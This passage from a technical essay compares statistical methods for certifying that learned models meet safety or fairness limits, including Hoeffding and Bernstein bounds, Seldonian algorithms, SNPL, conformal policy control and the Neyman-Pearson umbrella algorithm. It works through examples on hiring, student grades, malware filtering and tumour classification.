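A rare harm gets the same margin as one that occurs half the time, even though the frequency of a rare harm varies much less from sample to sample. An empirical Bernstein bound takes this into account by using the measured standard deviation, s. The version in the 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gives

variance-sensitive margin = s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(m − 1)

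The first term shrinks like 1/√m and is small when outcomes vary little. The second term accounts for rare, extreme outcomes that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks like 1/m.

Suppose a model harms 1% of the 10,000 people in a test sample, and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's margin is 1.22 percentage points, and the variance-sensitive margin is 0.36. Getting a 0.36-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality would take about 118,000 people. With 100 people, the two margins are almost equal because the second term of the variance-sensitive margin dominates. If the model harms half of the 10,000 people, the variance-sensitive margin is 18% larger than Hoeffding's.

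Variance matters most when an algorithm evaluates a new policy on data from an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, multiplies the reward from each recorded attempt by a weight. The weight is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Over a long sequence of actions, a few weights can become enormous, which makes b enormous too. The 2015 method reduces any weighted reward above a ceiling c to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the policy's performance stays valid, and c replaces b in the formula. It sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose c.

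### Approximate guarantees

Another way to shrink the margin is to assume that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is roughly true of large samples. The margin is then t × s/√m, or 0.16 points in the example with 10,000 people. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. Such algorithms can use the t-test or the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much an average would vary.

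These algorithms give up the guarantee that the failure rate stays below δ for every distribution and sample size. The 2015 paper compared the methods by computing 95% lower bounds on the average of a skewed distribution with occasional large values. It repeated this 100,000 times at each sample size from 20 to 2,000. The exact bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap stayed around 5% throughout.

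The approximations can be unsafe when the skew runs in the wrong direction, though they look harmless on this evidence. Rare large values make the t-test's lower bound on reward conservative, but they make its upper bound on harm too low more often than intended. Suppose a model harms 2% of people and the limit is 1%. In 13% of samples of 100 people, nobody is harmed. The measured standard deviation is then zero, so the margin is also zero, and the t-test passes an unsafe model more than twice as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

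Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their false assumptions. They also warn against calling an algorithm Seldonian on the condition that certain assumptions hold, when those assumptions are only approximately true of real problems. They note that medical researchers routinely rely on the t-test and the bootstrap even where the stakes are high. This is a fair defence of such methods for common outcomes and large samples, but safety constraints often concern rare harms.

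### How accuracy and solution rates grew with data

In early experiments, these choices greatly changed how much data the algorithm needed. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues ran the hiring example 200 times at each sample size, with δ = 0.05. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line in more than half of the runs, and it never returned one that broke the limit. The t-test version needed around 10,000 and also kept its failure rate below 5%.

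The same paper predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression underrated women relative to men by an average of 0.28 grade points on a scale from 0 to 4. The quasi-Seldonian version reduced the difference to 0.03, within its limit of 0.05, with only slightly higher squared error. It also returned a solution in every run. But each run trained on all the students except one, so the runs shared nearly all their data and don't measure how often the algorithm would fail on fresh samples.

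A further experiment varied the amount of data. The algorithms predicted which students would average at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness between the sexes, with 250 trials at each sample size. One definition allowed the shares of men and women predicted to do well to differ by at most 15 percentage points. With little data, the Seldonian classifiers often returned nothing. Once they had enough data to return classifiers regularly, they were nearly as accurate as standard methods, and their rate of unfair results stayed below 5% under all five definitions. Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but each produced unfair ones under at least one definition.

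In the simulation of insulin dosing, the 2017 version by Thomas and colleagues needed three to six months of data to make its first safe improvement, slightly more than the 2019 version.

Accuracy curves of this kind can make the gap look smaller than it is. The curves for the hiring example average only over the solutions each method produced, so they leave out runs that end in "No Solution Found". In those runs, the user still loses any improvement the safe oracle would have offered. Measuring the gap therefore requires both the accuracy and the solution rate.

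### Learning and testing on the same data

An algorithm can avoid the split if it corrects for having searched the data it uses for testing. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ equally among all the candidates tested. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on choosing clinical actions, applies this correction with exact binomial tests. Its method fixes a list of candidate policies in advance and can then use the safety data to pick the best of those that pass.

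The margin needed to test several candidates on the same data grows with the logarithm of their number. Under Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, testing 20 candidates on all the data gives the same margin as testing one candidate on half of it. With more than 20 candidates, the margin is wider than with an even split, although the algorithm can then use all the data to choose among the candidates that pass.

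In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) try to use the full dataset without incurring a statistical penalty for every candidate. Their method, safe noisy policy learning, borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about one person's data. A selection procedure is ε-stable if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. When ε is small, the selection depends so little on the particular sample that chance patterns in it can't have much effect.

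The method has three steps:

1. It scores each candidate policy by the lower confidence bound on its worst constraint. It adds random noise to the score and puts the policy on a shortlist if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops when the shortlist is full.
2. It computes new bounds for the shortlisted policies from the whole dataset, without noise but at a stricter confidence level.
3. It returns the policy with the best estimated performance among those that pass, or the existing policy if none does.

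If the user allows an error probability of α (the role that δ plays elsewhere), the bounds in the second step use

α′ = (α − δ) × exp( −nε²/2 − ε√( n ln(2/δ)/2 ) )

where δ is now a free parameter that the algorithm sets to make α′ as large as possible. With ε = 0.1/√n and α = 10%, as in the experiment, α′ is about 8.1%. The stability correction is therefore cheap. In return, the algorithm divides its confidence among a shortlist of ten policies instead of the full list of 2,949, which shortens the main term of the margin by about 28%.

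The experiment used data from a randomised trial at a large technology company, which wanted to send text messages to the users most likely to respond. A policy had to increase user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. Cho and colleagues compared their method with the Bonferroni correction over all 2,949 policies, and with data splitting that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose a policy. They drew samples of various sizes from about 13,000 observations and ran each method 300 times.

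With exact guarantees and 8,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in roughly 80% of runs, compared with 20% for the best of the four alternatives, which is the reported 300% improvement in detection. With 12,000 observations, the figures were 99% and 34%. At that sample size, SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's, counting runs that kept the existing policy as zero. SNPL never returned an unsafe policy.

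The advantage was smaller with approximate guarantees. At 1,000 observations, SNPL's detection rate was 50% higher than the best alternative's, but by 4,000 observations Bonferroni's correction produced larger average gains than SNPL. Approximation also had a drawback in small samples. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by one data-splitting method broke a constraint. The 44% is a share of returned policies, not of all runs, so it does not prove that the method exceeded its 10% limit.

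It is less clear that stable selection explains SNPL's success. Under the published formulas and settings, the noise added to each score at 12,000 observations has a scale of at least 29, while the scores can differ by only 1 or 2 because outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the experiment followed these formulas, the shortlist was nearly random. Ten randomly chosen policies could still do well here, because Cho and colleagues had already used most of a 1.2-million-observation dataset to build a list of good policies to choose from. A random shortlist would also need no privacy correction.

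Their synthetic experiment fits this explanation. It had stronger signals, but many of the candidates were poor. SNPL returned a new policy in 19% to 23% of runs, whether the list held 500, 1,000 or 2,500 policies, while Bonferroni's correction did so in 54% to 63%. Cho and colleagues attribute the result to settings designed for weak signals and plan to look for better settings. The text-message experiment still shows that the alternatives wasted data, since another method with the same guarantee did much better. But that improvement may come more from a short list of good candidates than from differential privacy.

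### Savings in model checking

The largest reported savings come from a neighbouring field, statistical model checking, which uses simulations to estimate how likely a system is to reach some state, such as a crash. The standard method uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate each unknown probability of moving from one state to another, dividing δ equally among these estimates. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of 2 to 134 across nine problems. For a model of how devices choose network addresses, the number fell from 61,140 to 455.

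Sharper intervals explain little of this, since on their own they cut the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average, in a calculation that assumes the least favourable probabilities. The larger savings came from not estimating probabilities that have no effect on the answer. For example, if a system is certain to leave a group of states through one of two exits, only the chance of each exit matters, and the algorithm can ignore the probabilities inside the group. It can then divide its allowed chance of error among fewer estimates, which gives each one a larger share.

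Safe learning algorithms could gain in the same way if they stopped using their confidence budget on hopeless candidates or on constraints they can check without data. But the savings depend on knowing which transitions are possible in the system, and a hospital has no comparable knowledge of how X-ray findings relate to disease.

### Weak baselines

Critics of this view can reply that these gains are all measured against inefficient methods, so they do not show how far current algorithms are from the statistical limit. Hoeffding's inequality with δ divided equally is a poor way to estimate thousands of probabilities. Data splitting and Bonferroni's correction perform badly when signals are weak and there are many candidates, the setting for which Cho and colleagues designed their method. A fourfold improvement on a method that wastes nine tenths of its data still leaves more than half wasted,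 while the same improvement on a better method might leave no waste.

Most of the repairs also change only constant or logarithmic factors. At every sample size, a 20/80 split multiplies the safety margin by 1.12 and the random error in choosing a candidate by 2.2, so removing the split would not change the worst-case rate of √(d/n). With only a few hundred examples, however, a constant factor can determine whether an algorithm returns anything.

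Loose bounds are a serious problem for rare harms but a minor one for common harms. In large samples, no valid general-purpose test of a single candidate can use a margin much smaller than the t-test's. With δ = 0.05, replacing Hoeffding's inequality can therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 2.2 if the harm occurs half the time, and at most about 56 if it occurs 1% of the time. The variance-sensitive bound already reduces the data needed by a factor of 12 in the example with 10,000 people.

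The hiring example allows a similar estimate for a whole algorithm, because the distribution is known. An analyst who already knew that a line of slope 1 does not discriminate could use all the data and the full δ to test that line alone. With about 2,200 applicants or more, the line would pass the t-test more than half the time. The Hoeffding version of the 2019 algorithm needed over a hundred times as many applicants, mostly because of its margin. The t-test version needed four to five times as many as the analyst. Some of that extra data is wasted through the split, the pessimistic prediction and the halved δ, and some is unavoidable because the algorithm has to find the line.

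## The case that the form of the guarantee creates the gap

Rigollet and Tong proved that for some populations the gap never closes, however large the sample. For these populations, their Proposition 3.1 shows that any rule whose constrained error is strictly below α has a minimised error at least α above the oracle's, even when someone who knows the whole population chooses the rule. The loss therefore comes from the requirement itself, since enough data would make up for both sampling error and wasteful algorithms.

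### A jump at the limit

The proof uses two rules. In screening terms, suppose α is 10% and a useless test gives everyone, sick or healthy, a random score between 0 and 1. Rule A flags everyone. Rule B clears only people who score 0.1 or less, so it misses exactly 10% of the sick and clears 10% of the healthy. The algorithm may also combine the rules by a weighted vote. If B has less than half the weight, the combination flags everyone. If B has more than half, the combination clears everyone who scores 0.1 or less. The share of sick people missed is therefore either 0 or 10%, whatever the weights.

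The oracle is allowed to miss 10% of the sick, so it uses rule B and flags 90% of the healthy. Under a limit of 9.99%, even the oracle would have to flag all of the healthy. The gap of 10 percentage points is this small only because the score is useless. If the low-scoring group held 10% of the sick and nearly all of the healthy, the gap would be close to 100 points.

A safe algorithm may return a rule that misses exactly 10%, but this doesn't get around the proposition, because a finite sample can't establish that the figure is exactly 10%. The earlier argument about two nearly identical populations applies here. If the low-scoring group held very slightly more than 10% of the sick, rule B would be unsafe, and with δ = 0.05 the algorithm could return it from at most 5% of samples. At any sample size, that difference can be too small to detect, so the same cap applies almost exactly in the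 original population. The average gap there is therefore about 9.5 points or more.

So the statistical part of the gap never shrinks here, even though the algorithm has only two rules to choose between. A learner that knew the distribution of the sick would have no gap. The theorems behind the √(d/n) rates avoid the problem because they either assume the learner has that knowledge or allow it to exceed the limit slightly.

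One objection is that the gap is permanent only if the low-scoring group contains exactly 10% of the sick, which would be a coincidence. If it contained 9%, rule B would pass a t-test more than half the time once the test sample included about 2,200 sick people. At 9.9%, that would take about 240,000 sick people. More data eventually closes the gap in any other population, though the sample needed may be unrealistically large. The objection is stronger when few people share each score, because a slightly stricter cut-off then flags only a few more healthy people. It is weaker for coarse tools such as short questionnaires, where a small change in the rule can affect a large group.

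### Replacing the error count with a smoother penalty

Rigollet and Tong's remedy is a convex surrogate loss, a penalty that changes gradually with the vote and is never smaller than the error count it replaces. Let v be the combined vote to clear a person, from −1 (all the weight is for flagging) to 1 (all the weight is for clearing). A common surrogate, the hinge loss, gives each sick person a penalty of

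max(0, 1 + v)

This penalty is 0 if the vote to flag is unanimous, 1 for a tie and 2 if the vote to clear is unanimous. Healthy people get the reversed penalty, max(0, 1 − v). Every missed sick person has a penalty of at least 1, so a rule whose average penalty on the sick is at most α misses at most a fraction α of them.

The algorithm minimises the measured penalty on the healthy, while keeping the measured penalty on the sick below α by a margin of order 1/√n. Convexity makes this margin affordable. Blending the best rule with a little of a much safer one lowers the penalty on the sick at least in proportion, and raises the penalty on the healthy at most in proportion. If the margin tightens the limit by ν, and some combination could meet a limit tighter by ν₀, then under the hinge loss

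increase in the best achievable penalty on the healthy ≤ 2ν / (ν₀ − ν)

There are no jumps, so the gap in penalties shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the smaller group.

However, this gap is measured against the surrogate's own oracle, the rule with the lowest penalty on the healthy among those whose penalty on the sick is at most α. Rigollet and Tong leave open how that rule compares with the true oracle. Their own two rules show how large the difference can be:

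| Weight on rule B | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged | Average penalty, sick | Average penalty, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 0.060 | 1.940 |
| 0.49 | 0% | 100% | 0.098 | 1.902 |
| 0.51 | 10% | 90% | 0.102 | 1.898 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 90% | 0.200 | 1.800 |

A limit of 0.10 on the penalty rules out every weight above one half. As the sample grows, the algorithm's weight approaches one half from below, and its gap in penalties approaches zero. But the surrogate doesn't remove the jump in actual errors, so the algorithm still flags every healthy person and its gap in actual errors stays at 10 points.

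The surrogate can also make the limit stricter than the user intended, because a sick person whom the vote flags by a narrow majority still adds to the penalty. Rigollet and Tong list two other common surrogates, the logistic and exponential losses. With votes between −1 and 1, even a unanimous correct decision has a penalty of 0.45 or 0.37, respectively, so no rule can meet a limit of 10% without rescaling. The hinge loss avoids this problem, but for two rules, α = 10% and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only with at least about 224,000 sick people. At that number, its bound on the gap is still at least as large as the largest possible penalty.

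The choice of surrogate also matters in practice. Kalan and colleagues trained neural networks to tell two kinds of particle shower apart in simulated telescope data, with a 5% limit on each error rate. On average, the networks abstained on 51% of cases with a surrogate that adds the penalties for the two lists, and on 43% with one that multiplies them. The additive version is better suited to convex optimisation, but it can penalise a case heavily even when only one list accepts it. Networks trained with it also made fewer errors on one class (3.2% against 4.2%), so part of the difference in abstention comes from leaving more of the 5% error allowance unused. Kalan and colleagues also leave the link between the surrogate's abstention and true abstention to future work.

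### Randomised rules

Classical statistics removes the jump by randomizing some decisions. When many people share the score at the cut-off, the best test under the Neyman–Pearson lemma clears each of them with the probability that makes the miss rate exactly α. In the two-rule example, a hospital with a limit of 9.9% could clear each low scorer with probability 0.99, and it would then flag 90.1% of the healthy instead of all of them.

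Kalan and colleagues use a coin toss differently, to solve a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose half of people are sick, each error rate is limited to 5%, and there are only two findings. Finding a occurs in 95% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, and everyone else has finding b. An oracle puts a on the disease list and b on the health list, so both error rates are exactly 5% and it never abstains. If the error rates must be strictly below 5%, each list must contain both findings, so the classifier abstains on everyone. The excess abstention is then 100%, even for a chooser who knows the distribution.

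Their randomised learner starts from two lists whose error rates may exceed the limit α by up to ε. For each list, it tosses a weighted coin. It keeps the learned list with probability

q = α / (α + ε)

and otherwise replaces it with a list that accepts everything, which makes no errors but causes more abstention. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, q is 0.83. A learned list with an error rate of 6% then has an average error rate of 0.83 × 6% = 5%. Each coin adds at most 1 − q, or 17 percentage points, to the average abstention rate. Because ε shrinks like √(d/n), up to logarithms, so does this extra abstention, which restores the rate that the strict limits had made impossible. In the two-finding example, a learner that found the oracle's lists and tossed these coins would abstain on 17% of cases on average, instead of all of them.

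The learner abstains more often the larger ε is relative to α, so randomising works poorly for very strict limits. If α were 0.1% and ε were still one percentage point, the learner would keep its list only 9% of the time.

The other drawback is that safety now holds only on average over the coin toss. A hospital that tosses the coin once and then uses the resulting list has an 83% chance of getting one that may exceed the limit, with an error rate of up to 6%. In the worst case, a list has only a 17% chance of meeting the limit, whereas the original guarantee required at least 95%. Tossing a new coin for every patient would bring the error rate over a large population back to 5%. But then two patients with identical findings could get different answers, and so could a doctor who ran the software twice on the same patient.

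### Safety on average over training sets

A further way to weaken the guarantee is to average over training sets. In place of the high-probability guarantee used so far, an average guarantee requires only that

E( harm rate of the returned model ) ≤ α

where E is the average over training sets. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that neither kind is strictly better than the other. An algorithm that returned a model harming everyone from 10% of training sets, and a harmless model from the rest, would satisfy an average limit of 10%. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 rules that out, but it allows a disastrous model from 5% of training sets. If all the other models had harm rates of exactly 10%, the average would be 14.5%.

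A calculation for the Ugandan study shows how many more missed cases an average guarantee allows. Suppose an algorithm sets a cut-off using the scores of the 382 sick people, all of which are different. With α = 10%, a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 lets the cut-off miss 28 of them, while an average guarantee lets it miss 37. This raises the average true miss rate from 7.6% to 9.9%, close to the 10% limit. But under the average guarantee, about 46% of training sets produce a cut-off that exceeds the limit, and about one in twenty produces a cut-off that misses more than 12.5% of the sick.

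*Conformal Policy Control* compares average and high-probability guarantees on a language model's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, with each answer split into separate claims. The task was to drop the less certain claims so that, on average, the share of false claims among those kept stayed below a limit. The method with an average guarantee met all 20 limits tested, from 0.5% to 10%. It kept at least as many of the true claims as Learn Then Test, which has a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

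This comparison probably overstates the effect of the guarantee, because Learn Then Test relies on concentration inequalities, and loose bounds may make it more conservative than its guarantee requires. The average guarantee requires the share of false claims to change gradually with the confidence threshold, a condition this task does not strictly meet because the share jumps whenever a claim is dropped.

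The paper's main method applies the same idea to policies. It starts with a policy already known to be safe and a more ambitious one that may not be. It mixes them by limiting how many times more probable any action can be than under the safe policy, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Starting from a low ceiling, it raises this limit until a cautious estimate of the harm reaches α. The guarantee is

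average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible harm and ε here measures the instability of the procedure, meaning how much the chosen ceiling changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and an average change of 5%, the bound is 0.24. The exact calculation is also too slow to use in practice, so the experiments approximate it.

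In one of these experiments, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without any control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design constraints. Moderate limits slightly improved the best designs it found, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A safety limit can therefore improve performance when unsafe actions are also unproductive.

### Treating people without knowing who would be harmed

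*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) applies an average guarantee to decisions about whom to treat. It counts a person as harmed if treatment leads to a worse outcome than no treatment would have. Nobody can observe this directly because each person is either treated or not, so the method counts a person as possibly harmed if they had a bad outcome with treatment or a good outcome without it. For each kind of person, it uses whichever of these two groups gives the lower estimate of harm.

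It ranks people by their expected benefit relative to their possible harm. It treats a new person if

(1 + possibly harmed people who rank at least as high) / (1 + people in the calibration sample) ≤ α

The added ones are the only safety margin. Jin and Egami's smallest simulations had 500 labelled people, about 62 of them in the calibration sample. With α = 10%, the method can treat everyone who ranks above the sixth possibly harmed person, so the treated range contains at most five possibly harmed people from that sample. An exact high-probability test with δ = 0.05 would allow only two, and Hoeffding's margin of 15.5 points would make certification impossible because it exceeds α.

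Over 200 runs of each simulation, the average harm rate stayed close to the 10% limit, and the average outcome came close to the oracle's. The remaining gap came from errors in the models that predict outcomes. The three other methods tested far exceeded the limit, so the simulations don't show how much a valid high-probability method would have lost. The averages also don't show how much individual runs varied. If the runs' harm rates were spread evenly around 10%, about half of the learned policies exceeded the limit.

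Jin and Egami also used data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted the treatment as successful if a person's belief score fell below 50 out of 100 afterwards. With a limit of 2.5% on harm, the method would treat 605 of the 667 people in the test group.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
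| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The limit lowered success by about two points, which is within the statistical error. But the harm estimate for the learned policy has a standard error of 0.9 points, so these data can't confirm that the policy stays within the limit, although the estimate is designed to err on the high side. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it measures harm as a share of all people, treated or not. A policy that treated a random 2.5% of people and harmed all of them would still comply.

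### What an average can hide

The main objection to average guarantees is that a user has only one training set. *Conformal Policy Control* calls an average guarantee natural for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population, but its average also covers calibration samples that the user never drew. If the user's own sample led to a bad policy, good results on the other samples don't help the patients treated under that policy.

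An average guarantee puts some limit on bad draws. If the average harm rate is at most 10%, at most half of all training sets can produce a model with a harm rate of 20% or more. But deriving a high-probability guarantee this way requires a much lower average. To ensure that no more than 5% of training sets lead to a harm rate above 10%, the average would have to be at most 0.5%.

For studies without random assignment, Jin and Egami prove that the harm rate of the policy learned from a particular dataset exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows, assuming that their estimates improve quickly enough with more data. A high-probability guarantee loses performance of the same order, because its safety margin also shrinks like 1/√n. The average guarantee thus narrows the performance gap largely by allowing violations about as large as the margin it removes.

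Whether this is a good trade depends on how many training sets the user will draw. If a hundred hospitals each set a cut-off using their own 382 sick patients, about 46 will exceed the 10% limit, but the average miss rate across the hospitals will be close to 9.9%. If a national programme sets one cut-off from one survey, that cut-off has a 46% chance of exceeding the limit, and it applies to every later patient.

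## How much loss is avoidable when one threshold is learned

We can calculate both the statistical and the algorithmic parts of the gap when there are two known bell curves and only one threshold to learn.

### Two bell curves

Suppose a malware filter gives every program a suspicion score x and flags those that score above a threshold. Within each class, the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for ordinary software (class 0) and 2 for malware (class 1). To limit false alarms, the filter may flag at most 5% of ordinary software (α = 0.05). The algorithm that learns the threshold may break this limit with probability at most 5% (δ = 0.05), and within the limit it should miss as little malware as possible.

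The oracle sets the threshold at 1.645, the score that exactly 5% of ordinary software exceeds, and misses 36.1% of malware. No other kind of rule misses less malware while flagging at most 5% of ordinary software. A score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as probable for malware as for ordinary software, and this ratio rises with x, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of malware.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets from these two curves. The obvious method picks the lowest threshold exceeded by at most 5% of the class-0 sample. It exceeded the limit on about half of the datasets, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

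### The umbrella algorithm

Their alternative is called the umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score. It has four steps:

1. Set aside n class-0 examples that played no part in building the score.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the probability v(k) that the k-th lowest score would be too low a threshold.
4. Use the score with the lowest rank for which v(k) is at most δ.

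The probability in the third step is

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of n. The formula follows from counting. A threshold is too low if it lies below the true 95th percentile of class 0, and the k-th lowest score lies below that percentile only if at least k of the n scores do. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the formula adds up the binomial probabilities of k, k + 1 and so on up to n. It never understates the risk, whatever the distribution, and it is exact if the scores vary continuously.

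With 1,000 points, the algorithm picks rank 962, which leaves 38 points above the threshold instead of the 50 that the obvious method allows. The probability of breaking the limit is 4.3% at rank 962 and would be 6.0% at rank 961.

### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest score in the sample. That score is still too low if all n points happen to fall below the 95th percentile, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The algorithm can therefore return a threshold only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means

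n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so the algorithm needs at least 59 class-0 points. When δ is 0.05, the minimum is roughly 3/α. A 1% limit requires 299 points, and the 0.1% limit on missed malignant tumours that Thomas and colleagues used as an example requires 2,995. Raising δ reduces the minimum less than raising α does. With α = 0.05, doubling δ to 0.1 reduces it only from 59 to 45.

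*Neyman-Pearson classification* describes a lung cancer dataset in which 31 of the 181 patients have mesothelioma. To keep the share of missed mesotheliomas below 5%, the umbrella algorithm would have to hold out 59 patients with the disease, almost twice as many as the dataset contains.

Without assumptions about the distribution, an algorithm can avoid this minimum only by deciding at random whether to return a threshold. With 30 points, it could return the highest score 23% of the time and nothing otherwise, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. No algorithm with the same guarantee for every distribution can return a threshold more often. Assuming a particular shape for the distribution removes the minimum, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* uses such an assumption to develop a threshold rule for bell curves.

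### The same data under two bounds

An algorithm could instead use a concentration inequality. For thresholds on a single score, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/2n) is valid for every threshold at once, so the algorithm can subtract it from α and choose the lowest threshold with at most that share of the sample above it. The table compares the two methods. A typical miss rate here is the median over possible samples.

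| Class-0 points | Exact method: points allowed above the threshold | Exact method: typical miss rate | Concentration bound: points allowed above the threshold | Concentration bound: typical miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 60.5% | no threshold | – |
| 600 | 20 | 42.8% | 0 | 85.3% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 40.8% | 11 | 60.6% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 37.5% | 377 | 41.2% |
| Oracle | – | 36.1% | – | 36.1% |

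With the same 1,000 points and the same guarantee, the gap to the oracle is 4.6 percentage points for the exact method and 24.4 for the concentration bound. The concentration bound needs 1,000 points to do as well as the exact method does with 59, and it can't return any threshold with fewer than 600.

The concentration bound loses so much for two reasons. First, its margin doesn't account for how little the rate of a rare error varies from sample to sample, so its typical threshold flags only 1.2% of ordinary software, compared with 3.9% for the exact method. Second, each unused percentage point of the false-alarm allowance adds more missed malware as the threshold rises, from 3.6 points near the oracle's threshold to almost 13 near 2.27, where the concentration bound typically puts the threshold. This is why its gap to the oracle is 5.3 times as large as the exact method's, even though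 it leaves only 3.4 times as much of the allowance unused.

### Why the remaining gap is unavoidable

The exact method uses no malware data, and a learner that knew the distribution of ordinary software (class 0) would have no gap. The entire 4.6-point gap therefore comes from uncertainty about where the top 5% of class 0 begins.

A better algorithm could avoid almost none of this loss. The earlier argument about two populations that are hard to tell apart applies to any threshold c above 1.645. Here the second population differs only in that slightly more than 5% of its programs score above c, so a safe algorithm can choose c or anything lower on at most 5% of the datasets drawn from that population. Only the number of sampled points above c helps distinguish the two populations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test accepts c when that number is low enough, and the exact method applies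 this test to every possible c at once.

The exact method's only avoidable loss comes from rounding. It breaks the limit with probability 4.3%, when 5% is allowed. Choosing at random between ranks 961 and 962 would use the full 5% and reduce the miss rate by about 0.2 percentage points. So with 1,000 data points, about 4.5 percentage points of the gap are statistical. The concentration bound adds about 20 percentage points of algorithmic loss.

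This is more informative than a worst-case bound because it applies to these particular bell curves. A designer who guessed a good threshold in advance and used all the data to test it would do no better than the exact method, which would choose that threshold or a lower one whenever the guessed threshold passed the test. The exact method can search through thresholds without extra risk because they are nested. Richer sets of rules lack this property.

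### When the score has to be learned

The example assumes that the score already ranks programs correctly. In practice an algorithm has to learn the score, and the umbrella algorithm uses half of the class-0 data for this by default. That leaves 500 of the 1,000 points for the threshold, which raises the typical miss rate from 40.8% to 43.4% even if the learned score is perfect.

An imperfect score adds a further loss, which can be measured in simulations because their distributions are known. Tong and colleagues used three features and about 500 examples of each class, with α = δ = 0.05. *Neyman-Pearson classification* used 1,000 features with 200 examples per class and 2,000 features with 300 per class, both with α = δ = 0.1. The table's true-score column gives the calculated miss rate if the algorithm were given the true ranking and had to learn only the threshold, from the same held-out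 points. All figures are averages over samples.

| Features | Method that learned the score | Oracle | True score, learned threshold | Learned score and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Linear discriminant analysis | 11.8% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| 3 | Random forest | 11.8% | 18.9% | 26.0% |
| 3 | Support vector machine | 11.8% | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| 1,000 | Sparse discriminant analysis | 10.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
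| 1,000 | Support vector machine | 10.0% | 17.0% | 62.1% |
| 2,000 | Sparse discriminant analysis | 10.0% | 15.2% | 24.6% |

Both papers generated these data from bell curves, as discriminant analysis assumes. With three features, it learns the score almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 7.4-point gap comes from the threshold. The split accounts for about 2.7 of those points, since using all 500 class-0 examples to set the threshold would lower the true score's miss rate to 16.2%. With 2,000 features, the score accounts for most of the gap even for discriminant analysis. The support vector machine loses accuracy mainly through its score in every case, and no improvement to the safety test would recover that loss.

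Real data show the same pattern. Tong and colleagues applied the umbrella algorithm to gene-expression profiles from 498 children's tumours, with a limit of 10% on missed high-risk tumours and δ = 0.1. It wrongly flagged 76.3% of low-risk tumours with a naive Bayes score, but only 6.5% with penalised logistic regression. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rate, 76.1%, for a safe naive Bayes classifier on a different set of tumours. That rate may therefore be due more to naive Bayes than to the safety requirement.

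One way to reduce the loss from splitting the data is to repeat the split and let the resulting classifiers vote. Tong and colleagues did this with up to 15 splits. For discriminant analysis, the probability of breaking the limit fell from 3.6% to 0.4%, but the average miss rate hardly changed. Since the vote made the classifier safer than the user had asked for, a lower threshold could perhaps reduce the miss rate and still be safe enough.

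*Neyman-Pearson classification* instead chooses the size of the split by cross-validation. This reduced the miss rate by more than voting did, especially in small samples. But according to the paper, the guarantee fails if the algorithm chooses a new size for each training dataset, so the user has to fix the size beforehand, for instance from an earlier dataset.

### A check against later experiments

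*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, from December 2025, combines the umbrella algorithm with neural networks and discriminant analysis for data in multidimensional arrays. Its main simulation puts the classes seven standard deviations apart, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. An oracle would miss fewer than one case in ten million, and a threshold slightly stricter than the oracle's would add almost no misses, so nearly all of the gap must come from the learned score.

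The exact formula still predicts how often the methods break the limit. With 75 held-out points, only the highest score qualifies as a threshold, and the predicted rate is 2.1%. In 500 runs, the two methods broke the limit 1.4% and 2.0% of the time. With 450 held-out points, the predicted rate is about 9%, and the observed rates were 9.6% and 8.2%. Without the umbrella algorithm, the same kinds of model broke the limit in every run.

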